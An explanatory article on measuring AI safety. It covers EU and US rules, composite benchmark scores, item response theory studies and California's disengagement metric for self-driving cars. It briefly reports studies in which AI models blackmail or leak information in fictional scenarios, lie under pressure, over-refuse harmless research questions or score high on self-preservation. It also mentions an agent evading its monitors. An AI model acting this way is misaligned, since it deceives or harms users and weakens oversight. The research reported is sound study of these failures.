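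The threshold soon began to look outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter* had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but in July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. That month, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), and the Act's text of July 27 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. A fixed threshold can also miss capable models, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute.

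### What the Code of Practice adds

Once a model crosses the threshold, no test score alone satisfies the law. *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate the model, document attempts to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) that the Act names risks but not the tests that would provide evidence about them.

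The more detailed Code of Practice is voluntary, but CSET (2025) explains that regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the Act. Under the Code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each, they set measurable risk levels in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each level would require.

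Benchmarks are only one of the permitted tests. Developers must also explore the model without a fixed script, to find behavior nobody anticipated. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and allow a margin for dangers the tests may have missed. They may release the model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

The EU's AI Office then receives a report explaining that judgment and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who doubts a score can therefore read some of the responses behind it, which someone looking at a published ranking usually can't do.

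Other duties concern the company more than the model, and a model's test results don't show whether the company meets them. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that its model contributed to, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Except at smaller companies, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of these duties, notes that the people responsible for risk must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

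However, CSET points out that the Code lets companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could accept very different levels of risk and both comply. Setting those levels in advance at least makes it harder for companies to relax them just before a release. CSET also criticizes the Code for requiring companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only in limited circumstances.

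*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce the Act since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU postponed other parts of the Act this year but kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

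### American laws that set no score

Three American states also rely on companies' own safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main duties, like those in California's law, apply to developers that have both trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

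Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which no other state required when SB 315 became law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A pass mark is easier to enforce than a framework. If a chatbot scores 88% on a test with a 90% pass mark, the regulator has little left to prove. An official who finds a company's framework too weak usually needs to show that the company broke a specific promise or left out something the law requires. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because "we will conduct appropriate testing" is much harder to violate than "outside experts will attack the model for 500 hours before release".

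But a framework can cover dangers for which nobody has a good benchmark, such as the theft of a model or an agent that learns to evade its monitors. It can also change as soon as a new danger appears, whereas a pass mark covers only what people thought to test when they set it. It is too early to say how well the American laws will work, since California's is less than a year old and the other two have not taken effect.

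Audits could make frameworks easier to enforce by letting an outsider check whether a company kept its promises, but they help less if those promises were weak. The EU's approach has the same limitation, although risk levels fixed in advance give its regulators something more definite to check than a general promise to be careful.

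## What a single safety score contains

A composite score depends on the test results and the weights someone chose for combining them. Suppose two AI models are tested on refusing harmful requests, resisting prompt injection and reporting honestly on their own work.

| Model | Refusal | Resisting prompt injection | Honest reporting | Score with equal weights | Score if refusal counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
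| A | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.843 | 0.878 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.863 |

Model B leads if all three tests count equally. If refusal counts for half and the other tests for a quarter each, Model A leads with a score of 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.878. If the other two tests are weighted equally, Model A takes the lead when refusal's weight passes about 38%, only five percentage points above its equal share.

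The totals also hide the results a buyer might care about most. Prompt injections work on Model A four times as often as on Model B, while Model B reports dishonestly five times as often as Model A. A company that wants an agent to read incoming email should probably avoid Model A, whatever the weights are. Choosing weights, even equal ones, means deciding how much each kind of failure matters. Artificial Analysis, for example, chose to give refusals more weight in its Safety Index.

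A test's stated weight can also differ from its influence on the ranking. If every model gets nearly the same result on a test, the test adds nearly the same amount to every total and barely changes the order.

### Tests that almost every model passes

Four of HELM Safety's five datasets test how models respond to harmful requests, and the fifth, BBQ, tests for social bias. Across the 81 models whose results Stewart and colleagues examined, average pass rates were between 92% and 94% on SimpleSafetyTests, on the harmful part of XSTest, and on a set of attacks collected by Anthropic. These datasets are saturated, meaning almost every model passes almost every item. They may still be useful for testing weaker models, but they do little to distinguish the models on the leaderboard.

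The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%, and the benchmark still separated closed models from open-weight ones. Closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, averaged 77.6%, while open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 50.7%. In an equal average of five benchmarks, this 27-point gap would contribute about five points to the difference between the two groups' scores.

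### Whether refusal is one property

Stewart and colleagues then asked whether HarmBench itself measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Two models can both pass 67% of the items but pass different ones. The items may differ only in difficulty, or they may measure different properties.

Item response theory, a statistical method used in human testing, helps to tell these explanations apart. It estimates the characteristics of the questions and of the test takers together. Here the test takers are AI models, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. In a common version, the probability that a model passes an item is

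*P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

The model's ability, θ, is how strongly it tends to refuse harmful requests. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates models above that ability from models below it. A model one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of passing if the discrimination is 2, but only 62% if it is 0.5. The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities, such as one for direct requests and another for requests to copy protected text.

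The researchers fitted both kinds of model to 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the responses, used the rest to predict them, and repeated this with five different splits. They graded the predictions by log-loss, a penalty that grows steeply when a confident prediction is wrong. The best one-dimensional model had a log-loss of 0.322 and a three-dimensional model had 0.258, which means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72% and 77%, respectively. Always predicting the average pass rate would have scored about 0.63, so a single dimension explains a great deal, but three dimensions predicted better in every split.

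The three dimensions are direct harmful requests, harmful requests set inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Dividing the items into seven subjects instead gave 0.255, which is hardly better, so the data are evidence against a single dimension but don't show how many there are.

Copyright stands out most. Abilities on direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.785, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Ability on copyright requests had a correlation of 0.451 with ability on direct requests and 0.603 with ability on contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's result on the copyright items depends mostly on which texts it memorized in training, since a model can't reproduce a song it never memorized, even if it doesn't refuse.

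Copyright might therefore have been the only reason for the extra dimensions, so the researchers removed those items and compared one dimension with two. Two dimensions again did better in every split, with a log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293 for one. The improvement was much smaller than before, which suggests that copyright accounts for a large part of the separation. The remaining improvement is some evidence that direct and contextual requests differ in more than difficulty, but Stewart and colleagues do not claim that it proves two distinct properties.

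The researchers also sorted 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of ability and compared the two companies' models within each band. If HarmBench measured one tendency, models of equal ability should have the same chance of passing any given item, whichever company made them. On 13 items, the two companies' models differed by more than chance would explain. When the researchers instead matched models on separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such item remained. With a second statistical method, the counts were 17 items under the single score and two under the separate ones.

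This drop fits the idea that the single score mixes different properties, so models with the same total are not really alike. But the separate scores come from the same items the researchers were testing, and could absorb real differences between the companies. Thirty-two models is also a small sample, and models from one company share much of their training.

The audit covers one release of HELM Safety, whose newest models are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method or a less strict pass mark. Newer models could show a different pattern, but anyone who wants to treat those models' HarmBench scores as a measure of one property would need to repeat the check.

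### Combining several benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to study eight benchmarks together. The researchers collected responses from 192 models and used the 134 with complete results to look for factors, underlying properties that make scores on different tests rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the differences between models' abilities, and three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so how readily a model refuses barely predicts whether it repeats common falsehoods.

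Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (the correlation was roughly −0.7). If a composite score weighted the two equally, a developer could make its model much stricter and the total might barely change.

Conversely, a score that leaves out over-refusal can rank a model too high. In *RefusalBench*, Kimi K2.6 and all four Anthropic models refused at least 95% of 15 control prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. A score based only on those prompts would have put Kimi K2.6 in the top group, even though it often refuses harmless research questions.

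A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which others it resembles. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, but its results grouped with a health benchmark, Health-ORSC, instead of with HarmBench. Both use a program that searches responses for particular phrases, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect this grading method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a single ability for each benchmark before comparing benchmarks, so their main analysis could not reveal divisions within HarmBench like those Stewart and colleagues found.

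Some evidence points to a more unified kind of safety. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including honesty, manipulation and resistance to human control. Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on others, a pattern Petrova and Burden compare to the general factor in human intelligence tests. Self-preservation was the notable exception, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on alignment in general.

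If this result holds up, a single score could be a reasonable rough ranking for the behaviors in these scenarios. The result may differ from the other findings because of how the researchers graded responses. A response must be both appropriate and helpful to get the top grade, so each grade covers the trade-off between refusing and answering, instead of splitting it across separate tests. One AI model also graded everything, so any general preference in its grading would make the behaviors look more alike. Its scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.84), but the model and the humans often disagreed about which specific failures had occurred.

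Scores on safety benchmarks for agents agree less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection, and R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior in records of other agents' work. All scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

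| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge: harmless records recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A different model comes first in each column. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of all 18. AgentHarm also counts a harmful task as safe if the agent tries it and fails, so the best score doesn't necessarily mean the model is the most reluctant to do harm. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies, 24 measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that did nothing could do well on them.

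Even the formula for a single test can reward the wrong behavior. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines two shares: how many of the records a model calls unsafe really are unsafe, and how many of the unsafe records it catches. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, for a score of

*F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69*

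Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones would avoid this, because the program would then score only 0.5.

### Weights taken from real use

Weights based on real use are less arbitrary than a benchmark maker's opinion. Yu and colleagues used each subject's share of queries to adjust Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates for exposure, and the same shares can serve as weights in a composite. The model's refusal rates on self-harm, hate, violence and sexual content have an equal average of 89.6%. Weighted by how often people raise each subject, the average falls to 84.6%, because sexual content makes up 86% of these requests and the model handles it relatively badly. But self-harm then counts for less than 1% of the score, so a model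 could stop refusing self-harm requests altogether and lose less than one point.

Exposure weights therefore need to be combined with a measure of severity. Yu and colleagues show how this could work for copyright by estimating a chatbot operator's yearly legal costs. In HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of copyright requests that used a jailbreak. About 1% of real queries contained a well-known type of jailbreak, and roughly 0.2% of copyright complaints led to a lawsuit. A service with 1,000 daily users might handle 3.65 million queries a year, and a typical court award was about $31,600. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, which the researchers round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

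Several of these inputs are guesses. Nobody knew what share of jailbreaks concern copyright, so Yu and colleagues used the figure for all jailbreaks. The largest awards were also about 100 times the typical award. Still, an operator can see which assumption in the calculation matters most and replace it with better data, which isn't possible with an unexplained weight in an index.

Court awards put a price on copyright violations, but self-harm has no comparable unit that everyone would accept. Yu and colleagues asked experts to judge severity for their benchmark on teenagers in distress. The burden they estimated also depends on a chatbot's popularity. In the scenarios about suicide attempts, it was about seven times as large for gemini-3.6-flash as for claude-sonnet-5, although the Gemini model fell short less often. A regulator deciding where to act first would want to know the burden,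 but a parent choosing a chatbot would care more about how it responds to one child, which doesn't depend on its popularity.

### How much of a score is general ability

A model can also get a better safety score by being more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happened with the models of the time. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale, and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. Each model's capability score was its value on this combination, the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation.

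The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

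| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
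| Sycophancy test | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. A developer could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and advertise it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks with negative correlations. The weapons result is unsurprising, since broadening a model's knowledge of biology also broadens its knowledge of dangerous biology.

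Closely related measures could have very different correlations. The correlation was −37.3% on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't contain enough information for an answer. It was 76.8% on the questions where the text does contain enough, because answering them largely requires reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind had nevertheless reported results on the second kind as a safety measure.

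Calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, is another example. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always says it is 95% sure, while another is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of about 0.05 and the second about 0.24 (lower is better), entirely because the first is more accurate.

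Commenters on the researchers' companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, challenged the method. One pointed out that more capable models usually come out later and may have had more safety training. The correlation could then reflect the history of AI releases more than the benchmark itself, and including more models with special safety training could lower it. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show causation and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that won't disappear as models improve.

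A safety gain can still be real when a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers about medicines, its users are safer, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues' argument is strongest as advice that problems more capable models solve anyway need less attention from safety researchers. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, and a test that produced random scores would also have a low correlation.

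Later studies again found that the relationship between general ability and safety depends on how safety is measured. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether 27 models would state falsehoods under pressure. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested whether agents choose harmful actions, a model's general quality had a correlation of only about 10% with its safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examined eight agents that operate phones. Their general ability had a correlation of 91% with one measure of their behavior at safety-critical moments and 24% with another.

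Wang and colleagues also checked how stable such correlations are. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with better results on two knowledge tests were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, a correlation of −44% between knowledge and safe behavior. When the researchers expanded the set to 40 models, this correlation weakened to −16%, and the correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 8% to 34%. Both changes could be due to chance. The researchers had earlier found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge in seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but it vanished when they tested 18.

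Models with similar knowledge scores could differ considerably in safety, depending on who made them. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between knowledge and safety averaged −14% in the blackmail scenarios and 26% for jailbreaks. Developers' choices in safety training could explain this pattern, but the study did not test for causes, and it included only a few models from most developers.

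## Miles per disengagement in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars had a single public measure for much longer than chatbots have. For about a decade, reporters and commentators compared companies by the average number of miles their test cars drove before a human took back control. The figures came from California, whose first rules for testing on public roads date from 2014. Each company testing there had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year how far its cars had driven themselves and how often they had disengaged. A disengagement is a switch from automated driving back to the human test driver, started by either the driver or the car's software.

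For each disengagement, companies' reports included the date, the vehicle, the type of road, who or what ended the automated driving, and a description of the cause in the company's own words, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation. The DMV gave companies no standard list of causes.

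Reporters divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, drove 635,868 miles in California in 2016 and reported 124 disengagements, or one every 5,128 miles. The same calculation could be used to rank the companies, although the DMV had not designed a ranking. DMV spokesman Marty Greenstein told reporters that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another", according to Claims Journal.

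The ranking could appear before the official data. In February 2019 the DMV briefly posted a year of reports, then withdrew them. A blog had already summarized the figures, and 9to5Mac's *Apple ranks worst in self-driving car disengagements, California DMV data shows* reported the result the same day.

### How the ranking moved

Waymo promoted the measure at first. In 2017, Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* presented a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles as a fourfold improvement. Waymo (2019) announced that it had halved the previous year's rate to 0.09, but added that disengagements in new territory were good because they revealed problems to fix. In early 2020, when the DMV released the figures for 2019, Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do.

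The table shows miles per disengagement. Most of the figures come from The Robot Report (2019) and the same publication's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*. Pony.ai's 2019 figure comes from TechNode's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy* (2020).

| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 41 | 206 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 5,596 | 11,017 | 13,219 |
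| Cruise | 1,254 | 5,205 | 12,221 |
| AutoX | – | 191 | 10,685 |
| Pony.ai | – | 1,022 | 6,475 |

When Waymo rejected the metric, its figure was still improving, but the Chinese company Baidu had taken first place. According to Pandaily's *Chinese Companies Among Best Performers in California DMV's Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Reports*, Baidu's four cars drove 108,300 miles with six disengagements. At Waymo's rate they would have had about eight, so Baidu's lead amounted to about two disengagements, which could easily be luck. Waymo drove about 13 times as far, so its figure was much less sensitive to a single disengagement.

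Baidu's ratio had also risen 88-fold in a year, which Piekniewski (2020), a critic of the industry, called "a bit extraordinary". South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google’s Waymo in California’s self-driving report?* quotes a Chinese news site that described the rate as one of the best measurements of a company's progress. But Baidu's own self-driving division said that comparing companies by the rate was "not that meaningful", according to LINE Today, and that the data were better for following one company over time.

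Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was inconsistent about the measure too. In January 2020 its founder Kyle Vogt called it a myth that disengagements meaningfully indicated whether a car was ready for commercial use. A year later the company announced that it had averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020, and more than 60,000 in the second half of the year, according to The Robot Report.

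Cruise also had the most miles per disengagement for 2022. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The low rate of takeovers by test drivers was little indication of this failure, which involved how a car with no driver behaved after a collision.

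### Why the ratio misled

Companies had a lot of discretion over what to count as a disengagement. The DMV has since described the old rule as covering every deactivation of automated driving, even a precautionary one, but Khan and colleagues found that each company used its own definition. Harris explains Waymo's definition in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo's test drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, but the company reported only the cases in which its simulations showed that the car would otherwise have done something unsafe.

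Waymo had a reason for this filter, since a driver taking over to be polite to a cyclist doesn't reveal much danger. But the count depends on how accurate the simulation is and which simulated outcomes the company decides to report. In *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020), the safety researcher Philip Koopman imagines a company that reports a disengagement only if the simulated car hits something. That company would not report a disengagement in which the car would have missed a pedestrian by one inch.

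The filter also affected how much progress Waymo seemed to have made. Waymo estimated from simulations that nine of the 2016 disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing, compared with 13 the year before. The rate of these simulated collisions per mile fell by a little over half, while the disengagement rate that Waymo advertised fell by three quarters. At the other extreme, the German supplier Bosch reported 1,467 disengagements per thousand miles in 2016. Harris warns that the two companies counted disengagements differently, so the gap does not mean that Waymo's cars were 8,000 times safer than Bosch's.

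Apple's record shows how much a definition can matter. In 2017 the company had asked the DMV to change the reporting rules, as MacRumors' *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies* (2017) reported, partly because it was worried about the press coverage that inconsistent reports could produce. Until June 2018 Apple counted every takeover. In July it began to report only "Important Disengagements", those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) gives the totals:

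| Period | Miles | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.32 |
| From July 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |

The ratio rose more than 6,000-fold. Apple's software may also have improved, but hardly by that much. Most press reports gave Apple's earlier rate as one disengagement per 1.1 miles, which mixes months from before and after the change. Apple also had a reason for its high early count. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* describes a letter in which the company said it told drivers to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone.

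Apple reported one disengagement per 118 miles for 2019. This was a hundredfold improvement on the press's figure for the year before, but a 17-fold decline from Apple's own figure for that year.

The type of road could change the ratio even if the software and the definition of a disengagement stayed the same. Koopman contrasts circling an empty block at 4 a.m. in good weather with crossing Pittsburgh's 446 bridges in a blizzard. Suppose a car disengages once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 500 miles on city streets. With half its miles on each, it averages 952 miles per disengagement. If the company raises the freeway share to 90%, the average rises to 3,448 miles, although the car is no better on either kind of road. A company that starts testing in the rain will probably see its ratio fall, even though it is starting to learn something useful.

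Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, whereas Waymo also tested in the suburbs. The mix of roads also changed over time. According to Khan and colleagues, about 60% of disengagements with a recorded location happened on streets in 2022, but only 24% in 2023.

California's reports also left out testing done elsewhere. Uber ended a pilot in San Francisco instead of applying for a permit and moved its tests to Arizona and Pennsylvania, which did not require such reports. Tesla told the DMV about a single 12-mile trip in 2019, with no disengagements. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, told The Verge that to make a company look better, he would "do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do the real testing elsewhere, as quoted by TechNode.

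This gap could also make a company look worse than it was. Fenwick (2020), a law firm, repeats an example from the reporter Jack Stewart in which a company tests unreliable new software near its California headquarters while running a smooth taxi service in Arizona. Only the software test appears in the reports. Simulated driving did not count either, although some companies relied on it heavily. Aurora ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day and was moving away from collecting data on public roads.

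### When the safer program looks worse

The most serious objection is that the ratio could reward dangerous testing. A disengagement may reveal a weakness in the software, but it is also how the test driver keeps people safe. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt gets a worse number than one that tells them to wait.

Two hypothetical programs test identical cars on identical roads for 10,000 miles. In each, the car gets into 100 doubtful situations, ten of which would end in a crash if nobody intervened.

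| | Cautious program | Patient program |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 100 | 20 |
| Crashes prevented | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Crashes | 0 | 1 |
| Miles per disengagement | 100 | 500 |

The patient program's ratio is five times as good, but it is the only program that crashed. If it reported only the nine takeovers that prevented a crash, its ratio would rise to 1,111 miles per disengagement, giving it an elevenfold lead in the league table.

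In Koopman's hypothetical example of the same incentive, a test car is about to run a red light late at night, and the driver, seeing no one around, lets it continue to avoid recording a disengagement. Chris Urmson, the head of Aurora and a former leader of Google's self-driving team, also warned that measuring companies by disengagements would pressure their drivers. Brad Templeton, a writer and former Google consultant, argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) that the state was measuring the quality of prototypes when the public's interest was in the safety of the testing.

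### Whether drivers really intervened later

People have predicted this effect much more often than they have documented it. The most detailed evidence comes from Uber. One of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018.

Uber kept its own version of the ratio, miles per "intervention". Morris (2017) reported on leaked documents showing that drivers had to take over about every 0.8 miles in early March 2017, slightly more often than in January. A year later the company was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles in Arizona, while Waymo was reporting nearly 5,600 miles in California. The *New York Times* article that revealed the target, excerpted in Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, also reported that managers faced pressure to impress top executives and to offer a driverless service by the end of the year.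 According to another excerpt in Boing Boing (2018), the Arizona team hoped to take the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride without any human intervention.

Uber was also trying to drive more miles. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that in October 2017 the company cut its test crews from two people to one, despite some employees' safety concerns. Uber said that the second person had only taken notes. Two former test drivers told CityLab (2018) that the partner had also helped them stay alert. Uber never gave operators mileage goals, but one of the two, Ryan Kelley, felt that some managers pressed him to add distance and skip breaks. Uber had dismissed both men for safety violations, and Kelley disputed his dismissal. Their accounts are more about fatigue and boredom than about any reluctance to take the wheel.

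The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) quotes Robbie Miller, a former Uber manager who had warned executives about the program days before the crash. Miller said that companies used absurd definitions to exclude thousands of disengagements and that the metric encouraged drivers not to intervene in unsafe situations. Miller had firsthand knowledge of such a program, but by then worked for a competing company and gave no data on drivers' behavior.

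Uber's own admission is stronger evidence because it was against the company's interest. According to Business Insider, Uber's 2018 safety report said some of its earlier measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers focused too much on miles without human help, employees might feel pressure not to take control when they should. The admission is good evidence that the incentive existed at Uber, but it does not show that drivers acted on it, since nobody published records of how quickly they took over before and after Uber set its target.

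The fatal crash is weak evidence for the effect. The driver was streaming a television program and looked up just as the car hit Herzberg, so she did not see the danger and choose to delay taking over. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigated the crash, named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" in its summary of the safety issues but did not blame a disengagement target. Arizona didn't collect disengagement reports, so California's rules could have influenced Uber there only indirectly, through comparisons with its competitors.

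Another of Uber's targets may have had more influence on the car's behavior. Business Insider found that managers wanted no more than one "bad experience", such as a sudden jolt, per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days after the document setting this goal went out, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They said this was for safety, because a false alarm could startle other drivers, and they expected the test driver to handle real emergencies. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the target caused the decision.

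### What the reports were good for

For years, companies shared little with the public beyond their disengagement reports, selected videos and glossy safety brochures. Claims Journal called the reports the only standardized public measure of the technology in the United States. Piekniewski thought the numbers were flawed but used them because they were "the only official numbers we get". Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, cited them as proof that the cars still needed human drivers. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in self-driving cars, accepted some of the companies' objections to the reports but found others disingenuous, because the companies could have explained each disengagement better.

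Very large differences in miles per disengagement probably did reflect differences in capability. A car that needs help every mile is almost certainly less capable than one that goes thousands of miles without it, even if the two companies count disengagements differently. Uber's internal figures fit its employees' description of immature software. The ratio was much less useful for comparing Baidu with Waymo, or for judging whether a car was safe enough to carry passengers.

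Comparing a company with its own past results was fairer than ranking it against other companies, but only if its procedures stayed the same. Cruise's miles per disengagement rose from 7,635 in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, Cruise attributed the increase to both upgrades and "revamped testing procedures", so the figures can't show how much the car had improved.

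Readers could learn more from the individual reports. Tesla's ratio for 2016 was dismal, with 182 disengagements in 550 miles. Harris found that almost all of them involved four cars on one long weekend in October, when the company may have been filming a promotional video. Readers could infer very little from the ratio about Tesla's usual testing.

Khan and colleagues sorted the reports from 2022 and 2023 by cause. About 24% of the disengagements with a known cause involved errors in predicting what other road users would do, and 21% involved planning the car's own path. Perception, meaning the detection of objects, lanes and signals, accounted for 17%, as did hardware and software faults. Unlike a figure of 13,219 miles, this breakdown could help an engineer or regulator decide what to test next.

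Poor descriptions also limited this use. Only 4% of the entries from those two years had distinct wording, because companies kept pasting in the same phrases. In the 2019 reports, Toyota's research institute described almost every case as a "proactive disengagement" by the safety driver, while Pony.ai explained each one. A few companies could also dominate the totals. Apple filed about 73% of all the reports for 2022, so an industry average for that year mostly reflects Apple's reports.

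### The rules of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules that ended disengagement reporting. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the DMV dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV wanted data that reflected how the cars performed, rather than companies' operating decisions or "conservative safety practices". With that last phrase, it conceded the critics' main point, that careful test drivers made a company look worse under the old count.

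The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out what companies must provide instead. Some of the requirements are taking effect in stages.

- **System failures:** malfunctions that stop the car from driving reliably and lead the test driver to take over.
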